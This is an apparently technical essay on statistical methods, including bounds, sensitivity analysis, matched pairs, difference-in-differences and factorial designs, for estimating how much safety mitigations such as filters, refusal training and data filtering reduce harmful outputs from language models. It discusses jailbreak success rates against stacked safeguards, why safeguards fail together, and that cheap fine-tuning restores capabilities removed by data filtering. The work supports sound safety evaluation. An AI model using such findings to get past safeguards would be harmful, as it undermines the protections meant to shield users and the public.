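If nobody recorded why developers filtered some models and not others, an analyst can't adjust for the reason. The analyst can still calculate which effects are consistent with the data, or how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Some methods can recover the effect despite hidden confounders, but they rely on other assumptions that may be just as hard to defend.

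### The range of effects that the data allow

Take the version of the invented example in which eight type A and two type B models have the filter, and suppose nobody recorded the types. The ten filtered models have an average harm rate of 12%, and the ten unfiltered ones 36%. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to bound the average effect from such data without assuming anything about how developers chose. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives his bounds by splitting each average potential outcome into an observed part and an unobserved part:

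E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × (the unfiltered models' rate if they had the filter)

E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × (the filtered models' rate if they lacked it).

Each unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average with the filter therefore lies between 6% and 56%, and the average without it between 18% and 68%. The effect could be as low as 6 − 68 = −62 points or as high as 56 − 18 = +38 points.

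This range always includes zero. It is always 100 points wide because the weights on the two unknown rates add up to one, and it would be just as wide with 2,000 models in the same proportions. The analyst has to make assumptions to narrow it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption contributes, as this table does for the example.

| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
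|---|---|---|
| None | −62 | +38 |
| No model's harm rate would exceed 50%, with or without the filter | −37 | +13 |
| The filter never raises a model's harm rate | −62 | 0 |
| Developers filtered models that were on average no more harmful than the rest | −24 | +38 |
| Both of the last two | −24 | 0 |

Assuming that the filter never raises harm rules out all positive effects, so an analyst who then reports that the filter doesn't increase harm is only repeating the assumption. For a filter that only blocks responses, the assumption is true by design if each attack gets one try. It would be wrong for the fine-tuning method STAR-1, which raised attack success by 45 points on GPT-OSS-20B, and the guardrails in NRT-Bench may also have made one model less safe. A weaker version, which *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) calls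 limited harm, allows the treatment to make a small share of cases worse. If an evaluator had reason to believe that at most 5% of responses would change from safe to harmful, the average effect could be no higher than +5 points.

The assumption about developers' choices is more informative, but misleading if wrong. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes the opposite assumption, that the treated cases would have had higher outcomes than the others under the same treatment. An analyst who believed that developers filter the more harmful models would conclude that the effect lies between −62 and −24 points. That range excludes the true effect of −15, because developers in this example mostly filtered the safer type.

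Data can sometimes show that two assumptions conflict. Suppose filtered models had a harm rate of 27% and unfiltered ones 24%. If developers chose to filter models that were no more harmful than the rest to begin with, the filter must have raised their harm rate by an average of at least 3 percentage points. That contradicts the assumption that the filter never raises harm.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

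In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst starts with an ordinary estimate and works out what kind of hidden confounder would change the conclusion. The simplest version describes the confounder as a trait that a model either has or lacks. Let p₁ be the share of filtered models with the trait, p₀ the share of unfiltered models with it, and δ the number of points it adds to the harm rate on average. Then

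adjusted effect = raw difference − δ(p₁ − p₀).

In the example, the hidden trait is being type B, which adds 20 points to the harm rate without the filter and 10 with it, so δ is 15. Since 20% of the filtered models and 80% of the unfiltered ones are type B, the adjusted effect is −24 − 15 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −15 points, which is correct. A trait with the same imbalance would have to add 40 points to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If 40% of filtered models and 60% of unfiltered ones had the trait, it would have to add 120 points, which is impossible.

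Hait (2026), whose software package *confoundvis* includes this formula, distinguishes between erasing an effect and making it too small to matter. In data on 5,735 critically ill patients, those who received a heart catheter had 6.3 more deaths per 100 within 30 days, after adjustment for recorded traits. Hait considered a hidden trait present in 40% of the catheter patients and 20% of the others. It would have to multiply the odds of death by 6.37 to erase the difference, but by only 3.39 to reduce it to two deaths per 100. A developer needs the second calculation, because a filter has to reduce harm by enough to justify its over-refusals.

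Many hidden confounders, such as a company's attention to safety, have no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, therefore describe a confounder by how much variation it explains. Suppose the analyst has fitted a linear regression of the harm rate on the filter and any recorded traits. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in who has the filter that the confounder would explain. R²_Y is the share it would explain of the variation in harm rates that the filter and the recorded traits leave over. The bias is

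√( R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) × s_Y / s_D,

where s_Y is the standard deviation of harm rates after removing what the filter and the traits explain, and s_D is the standard deviation of filter status after removing what the traits explain. In the example, type explains 36% of who has the filter and 90% of the leftover variation in harm rates. With s_Y = 6.32 points and s_D = 0.5, the bias is 0.71 × 12.6 = 9 points, as it should be.

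The robustness value is the strength a confounder would need if it explained equal shares of both. Its formula is

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ),

where f is the t-value of the estimated effect divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. Regressing the twenty harm rates on filter status gives a t-value of 8.05 with 18 degrees of freedom, so f is 1.90 and the robustness value is 0.82. A confounder would have to explain 82% of who has the filter and 82% of the leftover variation in harm rates to erase the estimate. At 73%, the 95% confidence interval would begin to include zero.

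The filter does reduce harm, as the high robustness value suggests. The actual confounder is too weak to erase the effect, but it still exaggerates it by 9 points. A high robustness value therefore supports the direction of an effect but doesn't show that its estimated size is accurate. An analyst concerned about a reduction of 9 points, from 24 to 15, can multiply f by 9/24 before applying the formula, which lowers the robustness value to 0.50.

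Cinelli and Hazlett point out that robustness to confounding doesn't depend on sample size. With 2,000 models in the same proportions, the robustness value for reducing the estimate to zero would still be 0.82, although the t-value would be more than ten times as large.

The robustness value depends on how the analyst arranges the data, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows. If the table has one row for each prompt instead of each model, most of the variation is between responses from the same model, and a reason for filtering a whole model can't explain that variation. In the example, the robustness value would drop from 0.82 to about 0.25, even though the estimate and its bias would stay the same. Strezhnev's correction divides f by η, where η² is the share of the leftover variation that lies between models. Here η² is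 2.4%, and the correction brings the value back to 0.82. In a published study of how rising seas affect attitudes to climate policy across US counties, the same correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

### Comparing the hidden confounder with recorded traits

A robustness value is hard to interpret without some idea of how strong real confounders are, and the strength of the recorded traits is one guide. In Hait's hospital data, the recorded traits multiplied the odds of death by between about 0.7 and 1.4, far from the 3.39 needed to make the difference unimportant.

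Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr* that putting a recorded trait's explained shares directly into the bias formula can greatly understate the bias. Suppose release date explains 20% of the variation in which models have a filter and 30% of the leftover variation in harm rates. By their formulas, a hidden confounder as strong as release date would explain 25% of the remaining variation in which models have a filter and up to 71% of the remaining variation in harm rates. The square-root term in the bias formula could then be 0.49, compared with 0.27 when the release-date shares are used directly, so the bias could be 1.8 times as large.

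For this comparison, the analyst must also argue that the recorded traits include the most important ones. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes making good use of this sort of expert knowledge as an open problem. For released models, there is little reason to be confident in that argument. Size and release date are easy to find, but developers rarely publish the likely reasons for adding a filter, such as poor results in internal tests. A hidden confounder twice as strong as release date is therefore quite plausible.

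Even when the effect estimated on earlier models is unbiased, hidden traits can also make a forecast wrong if they change how well the mitigation works and the target model differs from the earlier ones in those traits. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) develops a robustness value for this problem, based on how strongly a hidden trait predicts which cases were in the trial and how strongly it predicts the treatment's effect. The paper recommends multiplying these two strengths and comparing the result with the same product for recorded traits.

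### Limits on the odds of receiving the filter

Other sensitivity analyses limit only how strongly the hidden confounder affects who gets the mitigation. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version compares matched pairs, each with one filtered and one unfiltered model that share the same recorded traits. If π₁ and π₂ are the two models' true probabilities of getting the filter, the assumption is

1/Γ ≤ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ.

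Γ = 1 means the two were equally likely to get the filter, while Γ = 2 means one may have had twice the odds of the other for reasons nobody recorded.

Suppose evaluators attack twenty such pairs. In ten pairs exactly one model breaks, and in nine of those it is the unfiltered one. Assume the filter does nothing. If Γ were 1, either model in each of the ten pairs would be equally likely to be the one that breaks, and a result this favourable to the filter would have a probability of 1.1%. If Γ were 2, the unfiltered model could be the one that breaks with a probability of up to 2/3, and the result would have a probability of up to 10%. The probability is sure to stay below the usual 5% limit only up to a Γ of about 1.5. For comparison, *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020), which studied Chilean pupils who repeated a school year, could reject the hypothesis of no effect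 on later repetition up to a Γ of 1.34.

More pairs would help, but only up to a limit. If the proportion stayed at nine in ten, even an unlimited number of pairs couldn't rule out the possibility that the filter had no effect once Γ reached 9. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, gives a formula for such a limit, called the design sensitivity, in a test that also allows the treatment to help some cases and hurt others. Analysts can use it to judge whether a study is worth doing.

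Γ measures the bias in the worst pair in the data, not the average. As *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) points out, the true Γ is infinite if even one case was certain to be treated. Developers' rules often make a safeguard certain above some capability level, so it may be impossible to defend any finite limit on Γ, even when the average bias is moderate.

The marginal sensitivity model compares a model with the average of those that share its recorded traits, instead of with one partner. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, write it as

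1/Λ ≤ [e₀(x, u) / (1 − e₀(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ,

where e(x) is the propensity given the recorded traits and e₀(x, u) is the propensity given the hidden confounder u as well. Learning u may change the odds of having the filter by at most a factor of Λ. In the example, the overall odds are 1, the odds for type A are 4 and the odds for type B are 1/4, so Λ is 4. Comparing an A model directly with a B model gives a Γ of 16. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) proves the general rule that a limit of Λ implies a Γ of at most Λ².

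With Λ = 4, any harm rate seen among the filtered models could be up to four times as common among the unfiltered models if they had the filter too. Two of the ten filtered models have a rate of 20% and the rest 10%, so with the filter, up to eight of the unfiltered models could have had 20%, and their average could have been as high as 18%. By the same reasoning, the filtered models could have averaged as little as 24% without the filter. The average effect across all the models could therefore range from (12 + 18)/2 − (24 + 36)/2 = −15 points to about −26. The true effect lies exactly at one end of this range because type is as strong a confounder as Λ = 4 allows.

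This range is much narrower than Manski's, partly because the method only reweights harm rates that the analyst has already seen. Every filtered model has a rate of 20% or less and every unfiltered model has a rate of 20% or more, so even an unlimited Λ would imply a drop of at least 12 points. Ten models in each group are too few to assume that no other rate was possible. Treating each response as a separate case avoids this assumption, but then a Λ of 3 is enough to erase the estimated drop. That calculation is too pessimistic, because it lets the hidden confounder differ between harmful and harmless responses from the same model, when it can differ only between models.

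A range can also be too wide because of the method used to compute it. Dorn and Guo show that an earlier method for the marginal sensitivity model left out some of the information in the recorded traits. In their example with Λ = 2, the correct range for an average outcome was ±0.27, and the earlier method's range was more than three times as wide when the recorded trait had a standard deviation of 3. An analyst who used the wider range might wrongly conclude that a modest confounder could explain the result. Dorn and Guo's statistical guarantees are for continuous outcomes, so they fit harm rates better than single yes-or-no responses.

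These calculations usually have to be repeated for each new dataset and each value of the limit. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to return the bounds directly. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets of 1,024 cases each, with hidden confounders, and calculated the correct bounds for many limits. Training took almost 20 hours on one processor, and a typical run then took 2.9 seconds. On new artificial datasets, the network's 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5%.

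The researchers haven't tested the network on real data, and its training datasets had about fifty times as many cases as an analyst with twenty models would have. The difficult step in analyzing mitigations is choosing a believable Γ or Λ, and faster computation doesn't help with that. According to Frauen and colleagues, how to adapt sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models is largely an open question.

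### Filling in a table of models and mitigations

Two related methods, synthetic interventions and causal matrix completion, give a single estimate instead of a range. The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test condition, such as "encoded attacks, no filter" or "all attacks, with filter". Many cells are empty because nobody tested that combination. The methods assume that a few hidden factors determine the whole table:

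rate of model i in condition j = uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + noise,

where the u's describe the model and the v's describe the condition. Developers' choices may depend on the hidden factors in any way, but not on the noise.

To predict a target model's harm rate with a filter, synthetic interventions work as follows.

1. Find other models, called donors, that evaluators tested with the filter and in the same other conditions as the target.
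2. Find weights that combine the donors' results in those other conditions to match the target's results.
3. Apply the same weights to the donors' results with the filter.

In this invented example, P and Q are the donors.

| Model | Role-play attacks, no filter | Encoded attacks, no filter | Multi-turn attacks, no filter | All attacks, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 60% | 40% | 32% |
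| Q | 40% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Target | 36% | 28% | 32% | ? |

Weights of 0.2 for P and 0.8 for Q reproduce all three of the target's results. For example, 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36. With the same weights, the target's predicted rate with the filter is 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 12 = 16%. If the three kinds of attack are equally common, the target's rate without the filter is 32%, so the predicted effect is −16 points. Averaging the donors' effects of −8 and −18 would give −13 points.

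If the target's hidden factors are 0.2 times P's plus 0.8 times Q's, then its expected result in every condition is the same weighted sum of their expected results. This is why the weights work, and it holds regardless of why P and Q got the filter. Causal matrix completion repeats this for each empty cell, using whichever models and conditions have complete results. Helm and colleagues' method for predicting missing benchmark scores has a similar aim, but causal matrix completion also allows the gaps to depend on the hidden factors.

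There must be at least as many donors as factors, and at least as many shared conditions. The safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed had three main factors, which suggests a minimum of three donors. Ten or more would be safer if the results are noisy. That is still far fewer models than the flexible estimators need, and an evaluator could plausibly collect that many for a common filter.

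The method fails if the mitigation's effect depends on a factor that doesn't show up in the shared conditions. STAR-1 may be an example. If it harmed GPT-OSS-20B by overwriting the model's earlier safety training, tests of unmodified models might not reveal how fragile that training was. Matching the target also provides little evidence if the target's factors lie outside the donors' range, which a developer may notice as large negative weights. Finally, developers' choices can depend on the noise after all. If a developer adds a filter because one test went unusually badly by chance, that donor's results without the filter are misleadingly high. The method also requires results from the target, so it can't help a developer choose training data for a model that doesn't exist yet.

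### Proxies and negative controls

An evaluator can sometimes detect the hidden confounder with a negative control outcome, which is a result that the confounder affects but the mitigation can't. Suppose the filter in the example only checks answers about biology, and the harm rates of 12% and 36% are for biology prompts. The evaluator also asks for help with fraud, which the filter ignores, and finds harm rates of 19% for the filtered models and 31% for the others. The filter can't have caused this difference of −12 points, so other differences between the models must have.

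If the confounder affects both topics by the same number of points, subtracting the control difference removes the bias: −24 − (−12) = −12 points. This is the true effect on the models that have the filter, which are mostly type A; the average over all twenty models is −15. If fraud prompts were only half as sensitive to the confounder, the control difference would be −6 and the corrected estimate would be −18. A company that concentrates its refusal training on biology would cause this kind of error. The control is more reliable for detecting bias than for correcting it, and detection requires only enough models to distinguish the control difference from chance.

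A proxy is an imperfect measurement of the confounder. For instance, an analyst might guess a model's type from the safety section of its documentation. Treating the guess as the truth removes little of the bias. Even if the guess is right 80% of the time for both types, comparing filtered and unfiltered models with the same guessed type only changes the estimate from −24 to −21.6 points, so 6.6 of the 9 points of bias remain.

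Proxy methods correct for these errors with a second, separate measurement. One proxy should be related to the harm rate only through the hidden confounder, and the other should be related to the choice of mitigation only through that confounder. The two proxies should also have no other connection to each other. In the linear version, the analyst predicts the first proxy from the second proxy and the filter status, then regresses harm rates on filter status and that prediction. Documentation would fail as a proxy if companies wrote more about safety because they had added a filter.

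These corrections magnify noise. In the example, even if the analyst knew that the guesses were 80% accurate and that type B added 15 points, the correction of 9 points would have a standard error of about 4.5 points with twenty models. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 100 models, or more if the accuracy also had to be estimated. The corrections are also very sensitive to small violations of their assumptions. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) reanalysed a study of individual protest using several methods. The estimate from ordinary adjustment had a robustness value of 0.331. The estimate that used proxies was about twice as large, but its robustness value was only 0.011.

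### Models just above and below a threshold

When a developer adds a safeguard only above a capability threshold, a sudden change in the harm rate at that threshold is evidence of the safeguard's effect. The analyst fits one line to the harm rates below the threshold and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

Comparing models just above and just below the threshold assumes that, without the safeguard, harm rates would have changed smoothly with capability. The assumption fails if passing the threshold triggers several measures at once, as Anthropic's ASL-3 did. It also fails if a developer can influence which side a model falls on, perhaps by choosing how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities in the capability test. Even a perfect comparison gives the effect only for models near the threshold, and a developer's next model may be well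 above it.

Precision is the bigger obstacle. If harm rates vary around each fitted line with a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 10-point gap at the threshold with 80% probability takes about 40 models on each side of it, all close enough for straight lines to fit. No developer has released nearly that many, and pooling models from several developers doesn't help much when their thresholds differ.

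The design is much more practical for users or conversations. Suppose a company applies stricter refusals to users whose risk score exceeds a cut-off. There may be thousands of users just above and just below it, and the company could compare how often the model gives each group harmful help. That comparison would measure the effect on borderline users of one model, so a forecast for a new model would still require repeating it across several companies or releases.

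### Before and after an update

When a developer adds a mitigation to a model that is already in use, evaluators can compare the model's harm rate before and after. They also need to track other models that didn't change, because attackers may have become more skilled in the meantime. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the updated model's harm rate minus the average change in the others.

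Suppose the updated model's harm rate falls from 30% to 16%, while the average for five unchanged models rises from 24% to 30%. The estimated effect is −14 − 6 = −20 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would give −14, because it doesn't account for the improvement in attacks that raised the unchanged models' rates. Differences between the models that stay constant over time cancel out, including any hidden reason why the updated model was initially more harmful.

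The remaining assumption is that, without the update, the updated model's harm rate would have changed in parallel with the others. Whether this holds can depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting rate. The unchanged models' rate rose by 6 points, or a quarter. If better attacks raise every model's rate by a quarter, the updated model's rate would have reached 37.5% without the update, and the update's effect is −21.5 points.

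The timing of updates is a more serious threat. Developers often update a model in response to a new jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the harm rate measured then may be temporarily high. It could fall again without the update, for example because attackers move on. If they move on to the comparison models, those models' harm rates rise and the update looks even more effective. Testing all the models at several dates before the update would show whether their harm rates had been following the same trend. Evaluators also need to know that the comparison models did not change while keeping the same public names.

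Comparing one updated model with a few unchanged ones gives only a rough estimate. If shifts in the unchanged models' harm rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error with five such models is 4 × √(1 + 1/5), or 4.4 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −32 to −8 points, however many prompts the evaluators use. The estimate also covers only one update to one model. Predicting the effect on another model requires several such updates from different developers, each adding the same mitigation and little else.

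## What do experiments that switch a mitigation on and off add?

An evaluator who can run the same model with and without a mitigation can measure its effect without knowing why developers chose it for some models and not others. The model's size, its training data and its developer's attention to safety are the same in both runs, so they can't explain a difference in results, even if nobody recorded them.

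In the invented example, an evaluator who ran all twenty models with and without the filter would find changes of −10 points for type A and −20 for type B. The average would be the correct −15, even if nobody had recorded the types. The evaluator could instead choose ten models at random to carry the filter and leave the other ten without it. That comparison would also be unbiased, but chance might put more of the harmful type on one side. Harm rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points with the filter and 10 without it, so the random split would have a standard error of √(5²/10 + 10²/10), or 3.5 points, as an estimate for a large population split equally between the types. Testing every model both ways leaves only the variation in the effect itself, which has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the standard error is 5/√20, or 1.1 points. The random split would need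 ten times as many models to be as precise.

### Pairing by prompt

Pairing also helps within a single model. Some requests draw a harmful answer under almost any conditions and others almost never do, so using the same prompts on both sides removes much of the noise. If b of n prompts get a harmful response only without the mitigation and c get one only with it, then

effect = (c − b) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

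Prompts with the same result on both sides contribute a difference of zero.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, each protected by one of seven safeguards, using 100 harmful requests and three independent attack runs. One safeguard queries the model with several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. On Vicuna-7B, 43 of the 300 attempts succeeded only without this safeguard and 15 only with it. The safeguard therefore lowered the attack success rate by 9.3 percentage points (28/300), with a standard error of 2.5 points. If we ignored the pairing between attempts with and without the safeguard, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and we would need 2.3 times as many attempts to match the paired precision.

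This calculation treats the 300 attempts as independent, although each request appears three times. If the three attempts at a request always changed together, the standard error would be 4.3 points and the effect only 2.2 standard errors from zero. The attack also generated new prompts for each condition, so the paired attempts share a request but not its wording. Identical prompts would probably have produced more similar results and a smaller standard error.

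A paired result applies to one model, one set of attacks and one version of the mitigation. In the same study, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text stopped every prompt with a certain optimised suffix, but none of the attacks written in fluent sentences. A linear probe on the target model's middle layer stopped none of the fluent attacks on Vicuna-7B and 49% of them on Llama-2-7b. A separate classifier stopped 96% of them on both models. The classifier's block rate carried over because it doesn't use the target model's internals, while the probe has to be tested again on each model. If attackers adapt to a mitigation, its real benefit can also be smaller than measured.

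### One change in safety training, compared twice

Testing refusal training requires two trained models. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared ordinary refusal training with a newer method that rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is the product of its safety and helpfulness scores, which range from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, and a bare refusal gets less than one that offers a safe alternative.

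The researchers made two comparisons. The controlled comparison used two models similar to o4-mini, intended to differ only in their safety training. The production comparison was between o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new method but also a different architecture, different training data and greater capability. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. "Dual-use" prompts could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

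| Outcome | Controlled pair | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to dual-use prompts, model judge | Increased | +9 points |
| Safe responses to malicious prompts, model judge | About the same | +10 points |
| Safe responses on illicit topics, human reviewers | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Clearly unsafe responses, human reviewers | Fell by 33% | Fell by 50% |

The comparisons broadly agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. On malicious prompts, an analyst who compared only the production models would credit the new training with a 10-point gain that the controlled pair doesn't show. Similarly, in a further test with 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled models were equally safe, while GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3.

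Confounding is one explanation, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways that could make it safer. Yuan and colleagues suggest another: stronger models learn the new method especially well. In that case, the controlled result is correct for a model like o4-mini but too low for GPT-5. Training a version of GPT-5 with ordinary refusals would distinguish the two explanations. The controlled experiment has only one model per condition, so its error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

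### Removing material from the training data

Developers need forecasts for data filtering more than for any other mitigation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) tested it on models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, then gave both versions of each size the same tests.

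In one set of tests, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Their score was the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, filtering lowered this correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. At the three smaller sizes, the change wasn't statistically significant. Performance on other proteins stayed almost the same.

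The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A small model has little of the ability that filtering is meant to remove, so filtering has little effect on it.

Even at one model size, the average depends heavily on the test set. At 3 billion parameters, the drop was 0.342 on the six tests of retroviruses, which implies an average of about 0.07 on the other 25. An evaluator whose tests included no retroviruses would have measured a little over half the reported effect.

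The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. They found that further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even on the largest model. The measured effect therefore holds only while nobody retrains the model, which is a serious limitation for models with public weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release such models.

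In a similar Anthropic experiment on language models, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful capabilities. Like the protein study, this experiment measures what a model can do. To estimate a harm rate from this result, a developer would also need to know how often the model would use that ability when asked.

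Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, applied a related mitigation to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model scored 33%.

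Moonshot's removal of the hacking material lowered the new model's hacking ability by 9.5 points, according to the comparison that isolates the removal. Comparing only the two released models would hide this effect, because hacking ability rose by 48 points from the old model to the new one. Without the removal, it would have risen by 57.5 points, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain.

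Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The removal therefore probably affected mainly the later stages of training, which makes it a different mitigation from filtering pretraining data. A developer planning that kind of filtering shouldn't expect the same 9.5 points.

To test safeguards outside the model, an evaluator could compare Claude Fable 5.2 with Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. This would measure the effect of Fable's safeguards relative to those on Mythos, which may differ from their effect relative to no safeguards. Because each product generates its own response, the evaluator should also run the same tests twice on one of them to see how many results change by chance.

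### Cheaper substitutes for the full experiment

Few developers can train a leading model twice to test one mitigation. König and colleagues describe three ways to save computation, each of which replaces part of the ideal experiment with a substitute. The substitute can threaten external validity, meaning that the effect may be real but not apply to the target model. It can also threaten construct validity, meaning that the experiment tests a different treatment or measures a different outcome than intended.

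| Substitute | Validity most at risk | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | External | The protein filter had no significant effect on mutation prediction below 650 million parameters |
| Fine-tuning a finished model in place of changing its pretraining | Construct | The model may learn or forget the material differently |
| A cheaper outcome, such as a capability test in place of a harm rate | Construct | A model may be able to do something harmful but refuse to |

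Small models can be very informative about larger ones when the outcome changes smoothly with size. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But they report that such predictions often fail when the composition of the training data changes, and data filtering is meant to change it. Only experiments at a larger scale can show whether a trend continues.

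Extrapolating from the protein study to larger models is uncertain. If the drop on viral proteins kept growing at the same rate with each doubling of size, it would reach about 0.18 at 15 billion parameters. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.03 for the two measured drops. If those errors are independent, the extrapolated drop has a standard error of about 0.07, so it could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.31. That range doesn't account for chance variation between training runs or a possible change in the trend. The direction of the trend is better supported, since Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found filtering had larger effects in larger language models.

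Fine-tuning avoids the problem of size because the developer can use the target model itself, or one very like it. But it can work differently from pretraining. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where experimenters often fine-tune a model on the same private data several times to see how much it memorises. During pretraining a model usually sees each text once and often forgets it, so these experiments overestimate how much private data leaks. A developer who relied on them would also overestimate the benefit of removing private data before pretraining.

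The same problem arises if a developer makes a finished model unlearn dangerous material to estimate the effect of filtering that material out of the pretraining data. Unlearning and filtering might lower the harm rate equally in ordinary use, but earlier work that Maiwald and colleagues review found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing changes made after pretraining. The unlearning experiment would therefore badly underestimate how well filtering withstands fine-tuning.

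### Testing several mitigations together

Developers usually want to evaluate several mitigations, and each one's effect may depend on which others are present. A factorial experiment tests the combinations. With two mitigations, the four combinations are neither, each alone, and both. In an earlier example, refusal training halved a harm rate of 40% and a filter halved what remained. We assume here that the filter alone would also halve the 40% rate.

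| | No filter | Filter | Effect of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 40% | 20% | −20 |
| Refusal training | 20% | 10% | −10 |

The filter and refusal training each have an average effect of −15 points. The design is efficient because the same runs provide both averages. The filter's effects with and without refusal training differ by 10 points, and this difference is called the interaction. With 100 separate attacks per combination, the standard error is about 4 points for each average effect and about 8 for the interaction, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many attacks.

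Evaluators can combine k mitigations in 2ᵏ ways, or 32 for five mitigations. Testing a well-chosen fraction of these combinations saves effort, but then evaluators can't fully separate the effects of single mitigations from the interactions between them. For example, if three mitigations each halve a harm rate of 40%, an evaluator could test only four of the eight combinations: each mitigation alone (20% each) and all three together (5%). The estimated effect of the first mitigation is the average rate with it minus the average without it, (20 + 5)/2 − (20 + 20)/2 = −7.5 points. Its true effect, averaged over all eight combinations, is −11.25 points.

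If the evaluator takes logarithms of the harm rates first, the four combinations correctly show that each mitigation halves the rate. A small fraction of the combinations is therefore enough only if the mitigations don't interact on the scale the evaluator uses. The evaluator should give reasons for choosing that scale, because four results can't test whether the mitigations interact on it.

Filters that only block finished responses don't need separate runs. The evaluator can generate each response once, record whether each filter would block it, and calculate the harm rate for any combination of filters. Safety prompts and refusal training change the response itself, so the evaluator has to run each combination of those.

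### Why layers fail together

Some developers stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards miss 10% of attacks each and fail independently, both miss only 1%. In general, if they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

With ρ = 0.5, two safeguards that each miss 10% both miss 5.5%, more than five times as many as under independence.

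Differences in attack difficulty are enough to make two safeguards' misses correlate. Suppose each safeguard misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 55% of hard ones, and a tenth of attacks are hard. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, about 3.3% of all attacks get past both (0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 30.25%).

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a mean correlation of 0.585 across 15 pairs of safeguards on Vicuna-7B. After they accounted for how easily each harmful request succeeded against the undefended model, the correlation fell to 0.171, so shared difficulty explained about 71% of it. This explanation doesn't make a stack of these safeguards any safer, because its users still face both hard and easy attacks.

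The 0.585 figure shouldn't be used in the formula for another stack. The formula requires both safeguards to face the same prompts, but here the attack produced new prompts against each one, so the correlation shows only that the same requests tended to succeed. The 15 pairs also come from just six safeguards, five of which left attack success close to the 74% measured with no safeguard. When two safeguards do almost nothing, the correlation between their failures mostly reflects how consistently the attack succeeds on the same requests. Two independent runs of the attack against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.620, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher one.

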